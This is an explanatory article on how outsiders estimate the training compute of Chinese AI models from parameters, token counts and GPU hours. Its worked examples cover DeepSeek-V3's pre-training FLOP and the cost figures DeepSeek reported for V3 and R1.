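# Estimating the training compute of Chinese AI models from released weights and token counts

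## How training compute is estimated from parameters, tokens and hardware

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP/s measures speed, in operations per second. Researchers use training compute to compare models and track how fast the field grows. Some laws, including the EU's AI Act, also use it.

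Chinese AI developers often publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, and a technical report on how they trained it, but they usually leave out the total compute. Working out the total from a company's chips is no easier because, as the research institute Epoch AI points out, companies rarely disclose how they allocate their compute. Even China's total stock of chips has to be estimated. A tool in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate China's share of the world's AI compute since 2022 at about 10%, including Chinese-made chips.

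Outsiders therefore have to estimate training compute. Epoch AI does most of this work and keeps a public database of the results, though it acknowledges that its coverage may be worse for Chinese models than for others. Climate researchers need the same figure to estimate emissions. In *Hugging Carbon*, Wang, Ming and colleagues (2026) recorded what developers had disclosed about training 5,227 widely downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing weights. Developers gave the type of GPU (the kind of chip that does most AI training) for about 18% of the models, the number of devices for 8% and the running time for 3%. These figures cover models from every country. Because developers disclose so little about hardware, most estimates start from the model and its data.

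### Counting the operations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns to predict the next token. Its parameters, the numerical weights in its matrices, store what it learns. Training starts with pre-training, in which the model processes trillions of tokens. Post-training follows and includes supervised fine-tuning on chosen examples, reinforcement learning, and distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of another.

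Nearly all the arithmetic in pre-training is matrix multiplication, which is easy to count. To process one token, a layer of the model multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights. Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition, so it requires two FLOP. The forward pass, which produces the prediction, therefore takes 2N FLOP per token for a model with N parameters.

The backward pass works out how each weight contributed to the error in that prediction, going from the last layer to the first. For every matrix the computer needs two results. One is the gradient for the weights, which determines how to adjust them. The other is the gradient for the layer's inputs, without which the preceding layer cannot do its own calculation. Each is a matrix multiplication as large as the one in the forward pass. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a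 chapter of an online textbook from Google DeepMind engineers, has the algebra: passing b tokens through a matrix of p × m weights costs 2bpm FLOP forward and 4bpm backward, 6bpm altogether, and p × m is simply the number of weights in the matrix. So each token costs 6N, and D tokens cost

Training FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D.

The 2:1 ratio between the backward and forward passes has small exceptions. The first layer has no layer before it, so its backward pass takes only as much compute as its forward pass, and the weights are updated once per batch, however many tokens the batch holds. Epoch AI analysed both exceptions. Neither changes the estimate much in a deep model with large batches.

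The 6ND rule goes back to January 2020, when *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used it to compare models of very different sizes. The paper left out the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers, since looking up a row takes no multiplication. It also left out part of the compute for attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the others in its sequence. This part grows with sequence length. According to the textbook chapter, its size relative to everything the rule counts is T / 8W, where T is the sequence length and W is the width of the model (the length of the list of numbers that stands for each token). For a width of 8,192 and sequences of 4,096 tokens, the missing part is about 6%. For sequences of 65,536 tokens at the same width, it equals the rest, so 6ND gives half the true figure unless the model uses a form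 of attention that needs less compute. An analyst who applies the rule to a model with a very long context window should therefore check how much of the pre-training used sequences of that length.

Other design details also change the constant. Wang and colleagues put it between 5 and 8 for most language models and use 6 as their default. Estimates can also be off by a factor of two if they mix conventions for counting operations. Chips usually perform a multiplication and the addition that follows as one instruction, which some software counts as one operation. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the page that documents the rules for its database, counts it as two FLOP, as manufacturers do when they state chip speeds.

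The choice of N can cause a much larger error. Many large Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3 among them, have a mixture-of-experts design. In an ordinary model every token passes through the same feed-forward block in each layer. A mixture of experts has many such blocks side by side, the experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. The rest do no arithmetic for that token. A developer can therefore multiply the total number of parameters while the work per token stays about the same, and N in the 6ND rule has to be the number of active parameters:

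active parameters = parameters outside the experts + (experts per token ÷ experts per layer) × parameters in the experts.

The configuration files released with the weights normally list the numbers of experts, so anyone can check N. The estimate relies on the developer's figure for D, the number of training tokens, because the weights do not record it.

### Dataset size and tokens processed

D is the number of tokens the model processed in training, counting repeats. A developer may instead report the size of the dataset, which equals D only if training made exactly one pass over the dataset.

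In the 2020 experiments by Kaplan and colleagues, the models processed far more tokens than their dataset contained. The dataset had about 23 billion tokens. The standard run took 250,000 steps, and each step processed 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, for a total of 131 billion tokens. The models therefore went over the data nearly six times, and an estimate based on the size of the dataset would have found less than a fifth of the compute. The original formula, 6NBS, avoids this error by multiplying the tokens in a batch (B) by the number of steps (S). The letter D in that paper means the dataset. A widely used later explainer from EleutherAI, a group that builds open models, gives the formula with dataset size in place of tokens processed, which is correct for a single pass over the data but too low for several.

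If a report gives the number of passes over the dataset (epochs), analysts multiply it by the dataset's token count to get the total tokens processed in training. If it gives neither the number of passes nor the total, Wang and colleagues calculate the total from the number of steps, the sequence length and the batch size across all devices. If those are missing too, analysts use weaker evidence such as benchmark scores.

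### Chips, time and peak speed

The second method ignores the model and looks at the machines:

Training FLOP = number of chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilization.

Peak speed is the manufacturer's stated maximum, in FLOP/s. Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide* defines utilization as the FLOP a run achieves divided by the theoretical maximum. Engineers often call it model FLOP utilization, or MFU, when they count only the operations that the model itself requires. Epoch AI's worked example is ImageGPT, a 2020 OpenAI model. OpenAI reported about 2,500 days of work on a V100, an Nvidia chip with a peak of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s. With an assumed utilization of 0.3 and 86,400 seconds in a day, the estimate is 2,500 × 86,400 × 1.25 × 10^14 × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

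The assumed 0.3 is the weak point. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data from memory or results from other chips. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a 2022 article that set out both methods, collected the figures then known for real runs: 25% for GPT-3, 39% for Google's GShard, 43% to 52% for a team from Nvidia, Stanford and Microsoft that was trying hard to raise the figure, and 56.5% for Google's LaMDA. Epoch AI now gives 30% to 50% as typical for large distributed runs. Mixture-of-experts models tend to do worse, because chips have to pass tokens to one another to reach the right experts. Wang and colleagues cite a measurement by Meta of 160 trillion useful FLOP per second per chip for an ordinary model and 115 trillion for a mixture of experts on the same type of chip. Wang and colleagues raise their estimates for such models by half to allow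 for this overhead. That makes sense for energy and running time, which they are estimating, but applying the correction to a count of the model's own operations would be a mistake.

The two methods also count repeated work differently. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results from the forward pass and recompute them during the backward pass. The chips perform those operations twice, but the 6ND rule counts them once. MFU also excludes the repeated operations, so recomputation lowers it.

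Peak speed depends on numerical precision, because a chip can process more numbers per second when each is stored in fewer bits. FP32 uses 32 bits. FP16 and BF16 both use 16, but BF16 keeps the wide range of FP32 and is less precise than FP16. FP8 uses 8 bits and comes in two variants. According to *Resource Accounting for Transformer Models*, a post on a personal blog, the more precise variant suits the forward pass and the one with more range suits the gradients of the backward pass. Epoch AI's 2022 article averaged the peak speeds of the hardware in AI papers from 2021 and found 6.5 × 10^13 FLOP/s in FP32 and 3.7 × 10^14 in FP16, more than five times as much. On recent data-centre chips, the FP8 peak is about double the BF16 peak.

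Epoch AI doesn't adjust for precision when it adds up FLOP, so an operation in FP8 counts as much as one in BF16. This convention is reasonable, but an analyst who works from chip-hours must still know which format the developer used before choosing a peak speed. The analyst must also know which peak a reported utilization refers to, because 40% of a BF16 peak and 20% of an FP8 peak are the same speed.

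### One run by both methods

Suppose a developer releases a model with 100 billion parameters and reports that pre-training processed 10 trillion tokens. The configuration file shows 72 experts in each layer, 8 of which process each token. The experts hold 90 billion of the parameters. The active parameters are the other 10 billion plus 8/72 of the 90 billion, or 20 billion in total, so the estimated pre-training compute is 6 × (2 × 10^10) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

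Suppose the developer also reports that the run took 20 days on 2,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s in BF16. That is 960,000 chip-hours, or 3.46 × 10^9 chip-seconds, so at peak speed the cluster would have performed 3.46 × 10^24 FLOP. At 35% utilization the estimate is 1.21 × 10^24 FLOP, almost the same as the count. An analyst who knew only that utilization usually falls between 30% and 50% would estimate 1.0 to 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

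When both sets of inputs are public, the hardware figures are better used to calculate utilization. Dividing the compute estimated from parameters and tokens by the hardware's theoretical maximum gives a utilization rate, which can be checked against what a real cluster could reach. Here is the same run with some of the errors described above.

| Count | FLOP | Implied utilization (BF16 peak) |
|---|---|---|
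| Correct inputs | 1.2 × 10^24 | 35% |
| Total parameters in place of active ones | 6.0 × 10^24 | 174% |
| A dataset of 5 trillion tokens, read twice but counted once | 0.6 × 10^24 | 17% |
| Multiply-and-add counted as one FLOP | 0.6 × 10^24 | 17% |

The second row must be wrong, because no cluster runs at 174% of its peak. The two undercounts are harder to spot. A utilization of 17% is poor but possible, particularly for a mixture of experts, and the correct count would also imply 17% if the developer had trained in FP8 and the analyst divided by an FP8 peak of 2 × 10^15. The check catches estimates that are far too high but often misses those that are somewhat too low.

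### How much confidence an estimate deserves

Epoch AI prefers counting operations when there is enough information, because estimating from hardware usually means assuming a utilization rate. In a 2022 article, it gave the same advice and recommended using both methods where possible as a check. For the few models that allowed both at the time, the results differed by no more than a factor of 1.7. Those models were older and mostly well documented, since using both methods requires detailed information.

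Each entry in the database has one of three labels, which represent 90% confidence intervals. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of 31. An estimate is Confident if it requires no assumptions or if utilization is the only unknown, because utilization usually falls between 30% and 50%, a narrow range compared with a factor of 3. The estimate for MedBERT, a medical language model, is Likely because its developers reported the chip and the training time but not the numerical format or whether they used the chip's fast matrix units. Those two unknowns could change the estimate fourfold. The estimate for GPT-4 is Speculative because Epoch AI had only second-hand reports of the hardware and the training duration.

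These intervals are wide. For the hypothetical run above, a Confident label covers 4 × 10^23 to 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and a Likely label covers 1.2 × 10^23 to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Each model also has a single label for compute, parameters and dataset size, which reflects whichever is least certain. A Chinese model with public weights and a vague token count can therefore have a low-confidence label even though its parameter count is exact.

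Wang and colleagues provide some evidence of how accurate such methods are across many models. They compared their emissions estimates with developers' disclosed figures for 292 models. After they dropped the most extreme errors, about 74% of the estimates were within a factor of 2 of the disclosed value and 82% were within a factor of 3. Emissions depend on electricity use and the local power grid as well as on FLOP, so this is a harder test than estimating compute alone. However, developers who disclose emissions probably disclose more of everything else too, and outsiders most need estimates for models whose developers disclose the least.

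### Three scopes

The confidence bands describe uncertainty about a single agreed quantity, but much of the confusion over training compute comes from people using the term for different quantities.

The narrowest count covers only the pre-training run, which is what 6ND gives when D is the published token count. For a long time, pre-training was also nearly all of training. It took 90% to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, according to Epoch AI. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) gives the small size of fine-tuning as one reason to leave it out of the count, but notes an exception in Swift, a small robotics model whose fine-tuning used about 200% as much compute as its pre-training. That reason has quickly become weaker, because developers now put significant compute into reinforcement learning and other post-training for reasoning.

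The final training run includes pre-training and all the post-training that produced the released model. Reinforcement learning needs its own formula because the model generates text as well as learning from it, and the published token count doesn't cover the generated text. Epoch AI's database stores fine-tuning compute in a separate column from training compute, so a single figure from it may or may not include the later stages.

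R&D compute, the widest measure, covers everything a developer uses to create its models: experiments, failed runs, synthetic data generation, and the final runs. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates that total development compute is between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run, with a median of 2.2. That range is based on a handful of older models. The smaller versions of GPT-3 took 4.5 × 10^22 FLOP, about a seventh of the main run. For BLOOM, an open model, smaller versions took about 63% of the compute, and Meta put the total cost of OPT-175B at roughly twice that of the largest run.

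Direct measurement can give a much larger multiple. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) reports that the final models took less than 4% of the compute used to develop the speech model Moshi, so the total was more than 25 times the final training. Architecture design and tuning took 71%, and debugging and failed runs together took almost 14%. Moshi is a single project and small compared with large language models, and developers probably do more runs when each one needs little compute, so its multiple should not be applied to a developer such as DeepSeek. But Epoch AI found that final training runs also took a minority of R&D compute at three larger companies: OpenAI in 2024 and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai.

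What compute to count depends on the purpose of the estimate. Epoch AI's 2022 article advised against counting runs used to test and adjust versions of a model, because the final architecture is what matters for reproducing the result and developers seldom report the other runs. For regulation, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that developers should count all compute used upstream of the final system, including discarded branches and repeated calculations. They worry mainly about distillation, where a developer can train a model with little compute on a stronger model's outputs and leave out the compute used to train the stronger model. That worry seems justified, and the EU AI Act partly addresses it in a recital that counts synthetic data generation and fine-tuning along with pre-training.

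The two conventions also differ on models that start from someone else's weights, but here Epoch AI's gives the higher total. Epoch AI adds the compute used to pre-train the base model. Casper and colleagues would exempt it if the developer obtained the base model free and in the open, because tracing the history of open resources is often impractical and because everyone else can use them too. A company that fine-tunes a competitor's open-weight model could therefore report far less compute under Casper and colleagues' convention than under Epoch AI's.

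## DeepSeek-V3: an estimate that can be checked against reported GPU hours

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. It has 671 billion total parameters, 37 billion of them active, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives these numbers and also the GPU hours, which most developers leave out. Pre-training took 2.664 million GPU hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 chip made to comply with US export rules.

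Outsiders can therefore count V3's operations and check whether the chips could have performed them in the reported time. DeepSeek's engineers later published *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a conference paper about the hardware. It allows a second check because it gives the number of operations per token and the speed at which the cluster trained the model.

### From the configuration file to 37 billion active parameters

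The configuration file released with V3's weights lists the settings that software needs to load the model. It doesn't state the number of active parameters, but that number can be calculated from the settings. In *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models*, Zhang and Su (2025) used the file to calculate the size of every matrix in V3, so that they could work out how much memory training would need. Both work at Baichuan, another Chinese AI developer, and their total of 671 billion parameters matches DeepSeek's. The active parameters can be calculated from there in a few more steps.

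V3 has 61 layers (`num_hidden_layers`) and represents each token as a list of 7,168 numbers (`hidden_size`). Each layer begins with a variant of attention called multi-head latent attention, which compresses the token's list before expanding it again for 128 parallel attention heads. In each layer, attention uses eight matrices with 187 million weights, 63% of them in the matrix that turns the output of all the heads back into a list of 7,168 numbers.

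The feed-forward part of each of the first three layers (`first_k_dense_replace`) is an ordinary block of three matrices, each 7,168 × 18,432, with 396 million weights in all. The other 58 layers each have 256 routed experts (`n_routed_experts`) and one shared expert (`n_shared_experts`). Each expert is a smaller block of the same kind, with three 7,168 × 2,048 matrices and 44 million weights. Every token uses the shared expert, and the router sends it to 8 of the 256 others (`num_experts_per_tok`). These nine experts together have exactly as many weights as one ordinary block, because 9 × 2,048 = 18,432. All 61 layers therefore take about the same work per token, although a layer with experts stores about 20 times as many weights.

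| Part of the model | Weights per layer | Layers | Total (billions) | Active (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 187 million | 61 | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| Ordinary feed-forward blocks | 396 million | 3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Routed experts | 11.3 billion | 58 | 653.9 | 20.4 |
| Shared expert | 44 million | 58 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Router | 1.8 million | 58 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Output head | | | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Embedding table | | | 0.9 | 0 |
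| Sum | | | 671.0 | 36.6 |

The output head turns the last layer's list of numbers into a score for each of the 129,280 tokens in the vocabulary. In some models it shares a matrix with the embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for each token, but in V3 the two are separate. The 6ND rule leaves the embedding table out of N, which gives 36.6 billion active parameters. Counting it gives 37.6 billion and raises the estimate by less than 3%. DeepSeek's figure of 37 billion lies between the two.

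The routed experts hold 97% of the weights, so most possible mistakes concern them. Using total instead of active parameters would make the compute estimate 18 times too high. Omitting the shared expert, which has its own field in the file, would make it 7% too low.

The size of the download can also be misleading, since the files on Hugging Face hold about 685 billion parameters, not 671 billion. Most of the difference is an extra module for multi-token prediction, in which the model also learns to predict the token after the next one. This module has one more mixture-of-experts layer and a matrix that feeds it, with 11.6 billion weights in total. The files also store second copies of the embedding table and the output head, which add 1.9 billion.

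### The estimate and the hours

With DeepSeek's rounded figure, the 6ND rule gives

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

for pre-training. To compare this with the hours, an analyst needs the H800's peak speed. Zhao and colleagues reported that each GPU did 385 trillion useful FLOP per second, or 38.94% of its BF16 peak, so the peak must be about 989 trillion. The H800 has slower links between chips than the H100, 400 GB/s in place of 900, and is also slower at 64-bit arithmetic, which language models don't use. For the formats that matter here it is as fast as an H100.

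The 2.664 million GPU hours are 9.59 billion GPU-seconds. At the BF16 peak, the cluster would have done 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in that time, so the estimate implies a utilization of 35%. The FP8 peak is twice as high, so utilization relative to that peak is 17%.

The estimate implies 35% utilization of the BF16 peak, within the 30% to 50% that Epoch AI considers typical for large runs. Using the total parameter count would have implied 628%, which is impossible. But 35% doesn't show that the estimate is exact, because leaving out the shared expert would have given 32%, which looks just as reasonable.

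### What the 6ND rule leaves out

The estimate's largest omission is the part of attention that involves no weights. In each layer, the model compares a token with the tokens before it by multiplying a list of numbers for one (the query) by a list for the other (the key), and then uses the results to add up a third set of lists (the values). In each of the 128 heads, the query and the key have 192 numbers each, 64 of which carry information about position, and the value has 128. Across all heads, each pair of tokens therefore involves 24,576 numbers for the comparison and 16,384 for the sum. At two FLOP per number, one pair takes 81,920 FLOP in the forward pass of one layer. Training takes three times as much, which over 61 layers comes to 15 million FLOP per pair.

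DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on sequences of 4,096 tokens. If every token attended to every position in its sequence, attention would require 61 billion FLOP per token, or 28% of the FLOP required by the weights. But language models mask later positions to hide the tokens they are trained to predict, which leaves half of the pairs on average. Software that skips the masked pairs does 31 billion FLOP of attention per token, or 14%. Both conventions are in use. Zhao and colleagues calculated utilization both ways, and their lower figure, which they call causal, excludes the masked pairs.

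The textbook shortcut for this correction, T / 8W, would have given only 7%. The comparable figure is 28%, because the shortcut also counts masked positions. The shortcut assumes that the attention heads together are as wide as the model, but V3's are more than twice as wide for values and more than three times as wide for queries and keys. For a model with an unusual form of attention, analysts should calculate the term from the configuration file, which takes a few minutes.

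The file doesn't give the sequence length used in pre-training, however. The most similar field, `max_position_embeddings`, is 163,840, the longest input the released model is set up to accept. Assuming sequences of that length throughout pre-training would give an estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, even without counting the masked half of the attention matrix. With the reported GPU hours, that would imply a utilization of 226%.

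After pre-training, DeepSeek extended V3's context in two stages of 1,000 steps each, first to 32,000 tokens and then to 128,000. Each step processed about 63 million tokens, so the two stages together covered about 126 billion, less than 1% of the pre-training tokens. The 6ND rule gives 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP for this phase. Counting attention at full sequence length, without the masked half, gives 1.05 × 10^23, nearly four times as much. DeepSeek reported 119,000 GPU hours for the extension, which implies a utilization of 7% under the first estimate and a far more believable 25% under the second. Even the second estimate adds only about 3% to the compute of the whole run.

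Multi-token prediction adds between 4% and 5% to the main model's training compute per token. The extra module is active throughout pre-training, and for each token it runs one more layer, the matrix that feeds that layer, and the output head a second time. Together these have 1.6 billion active weights, which take about 10 billion FLOP per token to train.

Here is the estimate with each piece added in turn. All rows use 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.664 million hours.

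| Count | Billion FLOP per token | Total FLOP | Share of BF16 peak | Share of FP8 peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6ND with 37 billion parameters | 222 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 35% | 17% |
| 6ND with 36.6 billion (no embedding table) | 220 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 34% | 17% |
| Plus attention, masked half left out | 250 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 39% | 20% |
| Plus multi-token prediction | 261 | 3.9 × 10^24 | 41% | 20% |
| The same, with the masked half counted | 292 | 4.3 × 10^24 | 46% | 23% |

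DeepSeek's own figure agrees with the third row. Zhao and colleagues put the training cost of V3 at about 250 billion FLOP per token for sequences of 4,096 tokens. This is too low to include the 10 billion for multi-token prediction, so they apparently left it out. Their cost table should be read with some care, because it gives 394 billion for Qwen-72B, a dense model whose 72 billion parameters alone would take 6 × 72 = 432 billion. But other numbers in the paper support the V3 figure. The cluster of 2,048 GPUs trained on 272.8 billion tokens a day, or 1,542 tokens per second for each GPU. Dividing the 385 trillion FLOP per second by this speed again gives 250 billion per token. When Zhao and colleagues counted the masked half of attention, they had 432 trillion FLOP per second, which gives 280 billion per token. The layer-by-layer count without multi-token prediction gives 281 billion.

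An estimate based only on the weights and the token count would thus have been about 11% below DeepSeek's own count and 15% below the fullest count that leaves out masked positions. Both gaps are small compared with the factor of 3 that Epoch AI allows for its most confident estimates. The best single figure for V3's pre-training is probably 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but 3.3 × 10^24 is better for comparing V3 with other models whose compute was also estimated with the plain 6ND rule.

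### Whether the utilization is plausible

A utilization of 39% is high for V3, though it would be ordinary for a dense model trained in BF16. Mixture-of-experts models usually have lower utilization, and DeepSeek trained V3 on chips with slow interconnects. Part of the explanation is that DeepSeek did most of the matrix multiplication in FP8, so a percentage of the BF16 peak overstates how efficiently the chips were used. A developer that worked entirely in FP8 could in principle exceed 100% of the BF16 peak.

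Using the FP8 peak errs in the other direction, because only part of the computation ran in FP8. DeepSeek used FP8 for the attention projections, the experts and the ordinary feed-forward blocks, but kept the output head, the router and the comparisons between tokens in higher precision because errors there would have accumulated. Of the 250 billion FLOP per token, about 214 billion were in FP8 and 37 billion in BF16 or higher precision. A GPU that ran each part at the peak speed for its format would need 0.145 milliseconds per token. DeepSeek's GPUs took 0.649 milliseconds, so they reached about 22% of peak throughput for this mix of formats.

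That is on the low side, and Zhao and colleagues explain some of the lost time. DeepSeek split the model's layers among groups of GPUs, and about 2 of the 20 seconds in each training step went to pipeline bubbles, in which GPUs sit idle waiting for another group's results. Up to 20 of the processor blocks on each H800 handled communication instead of the model's arithmetic. FP8 also added overhead, because DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small tiles to preserve accuracy, and the chip has to move partial results between two kinds of core to apply the scaling factors.

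So the reported speed requires very good engineering but is within the hardware's limits. Other developers can test part of it, since DeepSeek has released its code for communication between experts and for FP8 multiplication.

### What the hours cannot confirm

This check may not test the token count. DeepSeek reported that each trillion tokens took 180,000 GPU hours, and 14.8 × 180,000 is exactly the reported total of 2,664,000. The total therefore seems to be a measured rate multiplied by the token count, not a figure read from the cluster's logs. If so, the token count cancels out of the comparison. The 35% then depends only on the active parameters, the peak speed and the hours per trillion tokens, and it would be the same if V3 had processed 20 trillion tokens.

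The rate is well supported. At the 272.8 billion tokens a day that Zhao and colleagues reported, a trillion tokens would take 180,200 GPU hours. At their step time of 19.926 seconds, each step processed 62.9 million tokens, or 15,360 sequences of 4,096 tokens, which matches the batch size the technical report gives for nearly all of pre-training. Inventing one of these numbers would have meant adjusting several others in two papers published months apart, though all of them come from DeepSeek.

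Evidence for the token count is weaker. At the reported rate, 2,048 GPUs would need 54 days to process 14.8 trillion tokens without interruption. DeepSeek said that pre-training took less than two months. In 61 days the same cluster could have processed at most 16.6 trillion tokens, so the true count could exceed the reported one by at most about 12% if the reported cluster size and duration are correct. No public figure settles whether they are. The cluster probably had faults during the run, because Zhao and colleagues describe how crashed machines and memory errors often force time-consuming restarts. Any time lost this way would come on top of the 2.664 million hours, raising the cost of training but not the 6ND estimate.

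### The $5.576 million figure

DeepSeek also put a price on the run, and this number became far better known than the hours behind it. It assumed that an H800 rents for $2 an hour and multiplied:

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Context extension | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

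DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster, so the $2 per GPU hour is a stand-in for the cost of buying, housing and powering the chips, not a price it paid. At $3, the estimate for the same run would be $8.4 million. The 5,000 GPU hours of post-training don't include the reinforcement learning that later turned V3 into the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

The report states that the total excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". An ablation experiment removes or changes one feature of a model to see what it contributes. Many readers overlooked this sentence. Willison's blog post *deepseek v3* concluded that it was now possible to train a frontier-class model for less than $6 million. It compared V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from Meta that took 30.84 million GPU hours, 11 times as many as V3, on a similar number of tokens. The Interconnects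 newsletter article *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* objected that "the cited numbers are not yet true". A note added later explained that this was aimed at the public reaction, since DeepSeek had said that its costs were not the full picture.

The comparison with Llama is fair within limits. Zhao and colleagues give 2,448 billion FLOP per token for the Meta model, which comes to 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP over 15 trillion tokens, ten times V3's count on the same basis. That tenfold difference explains nearly all of the gap in GPU hours, since the chips did similar amounts of arithmetic per hour. Implied utilization was about 33% of the BF16 peak for Llama and 39% for V3. V3 needs far less arithmetic per token because so few of its parameters are active.

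The exclusion matters because the $5.576 million omits the earlier research that produced a design needing a tenth of the arithmetic. V3 took its attention variant and mixture-of-experts design from an earlier model, DeepSeek-V2, whose training isn't included in the total. Zhao and colleagues describe how DeepSeek developed the newer parts: it tested each technique extensively on small models, did minimal tuning at large scale, and combined everything in one full run. To test FP8, for example, the company trained versions of DeepSeek-V2 with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, with and without FP8, and found that FP8 reduced accuracy by less than 0.25%.

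A test of this kind on a model the size of DeepSeek-V2, with 21 billion active parameters, takes about 6 × 10^22 FLOP for half a trillion tokens. That is 2% of V3's pre-training compute, so fifty such tests would use as much as the final run. The technical report gives the sizes and token counts of some ablation runs, so outsiders can estimate those the same way as V3, but DeepSeek had no reason to publish every run, especially the failed ones.

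No one outside DeepSeek knows how much compute it used to develop V3, but other developers' ratios allow a rough estimate. If total development compute was 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run, as at the handful of older developers described above, V3 cost between $6.7 million and $22 million at DeepSeek's rental price, or $12 million at the median ratio of 2.2. These figures are probably low for a company that was trying so many new techniques, and the share of compute that MiniMax and Z.ai spent on experiments also suggests a higher multiple. Renting the 2,048 GPUs for a full year at $2 per GPU-hour would cost $36 million, whether DeepSeek used them for final runs or experiments.

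Larger cost totals can be consistent with the $5.576 million rental figure, because they can include the purchase price of all the company's chips, its salaries, or several years of research that also produced other models. Comparing the figures requires knowing which of these the larger total covers. For instance, the chips also train later models, so charging their full price to V3 would exaggerate its cost about as badly as the rental figure understates the cost of developing it. The price of the chips doesn't affect the compute estimate. If the 14.8 trillion token count is right, pre-training V3 took between 3.3 and 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP, depending on how one counts.

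## DeepSeek-R1: the $294,000 figure and the compute of reinforcement learning

DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model that writes out a long chain of working before it answers. DeepSeek built it on V3's pre-trained base and released it in January 2025. R1 has the same architecture and 37 billion active parameters as V3, so the two differ in their post-training, mostly in reinforcement learning.

The first version of DeepSeek's paper on R1 gave no training cost. In September 2025 *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, and its supplement put the cost at $294,000. DeepSeek calculated this figure, like V3's $5.576 million, by multiplying GPU hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour. Converting those hours to FLOP is harder than for V3, because DeepSeek has not said how many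 tokens the reinforcement learning processed.

### Answers, scores and updates

In reinforcement learning, the model has to write the text it learns from. The clearest example is R1-Zero, an experimental model that DeepSeek trained from V3's base by reinforcement learning alone. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's full report on R1 and R1-Zero, describes the procedure. For each question, the model writes 16 separate answers. A program scores mathematics answers by comparing the final result with the known solution, and code by running it against hidden tests. The training software then adjusts the weights to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

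DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), judges each answer against the others for the same question:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the rewards don't differ, and the model learns nothing from the group about which answers to prefer, although generating the group took as much compute as any other.

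Writing a token takes one forward pass, or 2N FLOP for N active parameters. Learning from it costs 6N, as in pre-training. So

reinforcement learning FLOP ≈ 2N × generated tokens + 6N × trained tokens.

If the model trains once on everything it writes, the cost is 8N per token, only a third more than in pre-training.

Some methods need more passes than this. GRPO compares the model with a recent copy of itself to keep each update from changing it too much, and running that copy over the answers adds about 2N per token. The older proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second model of similar size to predict rewards, which can nearly double the compute. For answers that no program can check, such as essays, DeepSeek uses reward models with the same architecture as R1. Attention also adds compute. V3 compresses its record of earlier tokens, which saves memory but takes more arithmetic when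 the model generates text. According to Epoch AI, attention takes as much arithmetic as the weights once about 5,000 tokens precede the one being generated. A full count for R1-Zero is therefore probably 10N to 12N per token, but this correction is small compared with the uncertainty in the number of tokens.

An analyst can't tell from the released weights how many answers the model generated during reinforcement learning. R1's files have the same layout as V3's, and only the values in them differ. The same change in a weight could result from a million answers or a hundred million, and the answers are not in the download. An analyst also can't assume that the formula's two token counts, for generation and for training, are equal. To make fine-tuning data for R1, DeepSeek had a model answer each question several times and kept only the correct answers, so it generated more tokens than it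 kept. It then trained on the kept data two or three times, so the model processed more tokens in training than the dataset contained.

### The 147,000 hours

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Compared with V3's 2.788 million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 | 3.6% |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 | 0.2% |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 | 1.5% |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 | 5.3% |

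The GPU hours are the cluster size multiplied by the running times that DeepSeek gives. R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 GPUs, or 101,376 GPU hours, and R1 took about 80 hours on the same number, or 40,960. Some press accounts confused the two runs. A Reuters report carried by CTV News gave the price as $294,000 and the training time as 80 hours on 512 chips, but 80 hours on those chips would cost only $82,000.

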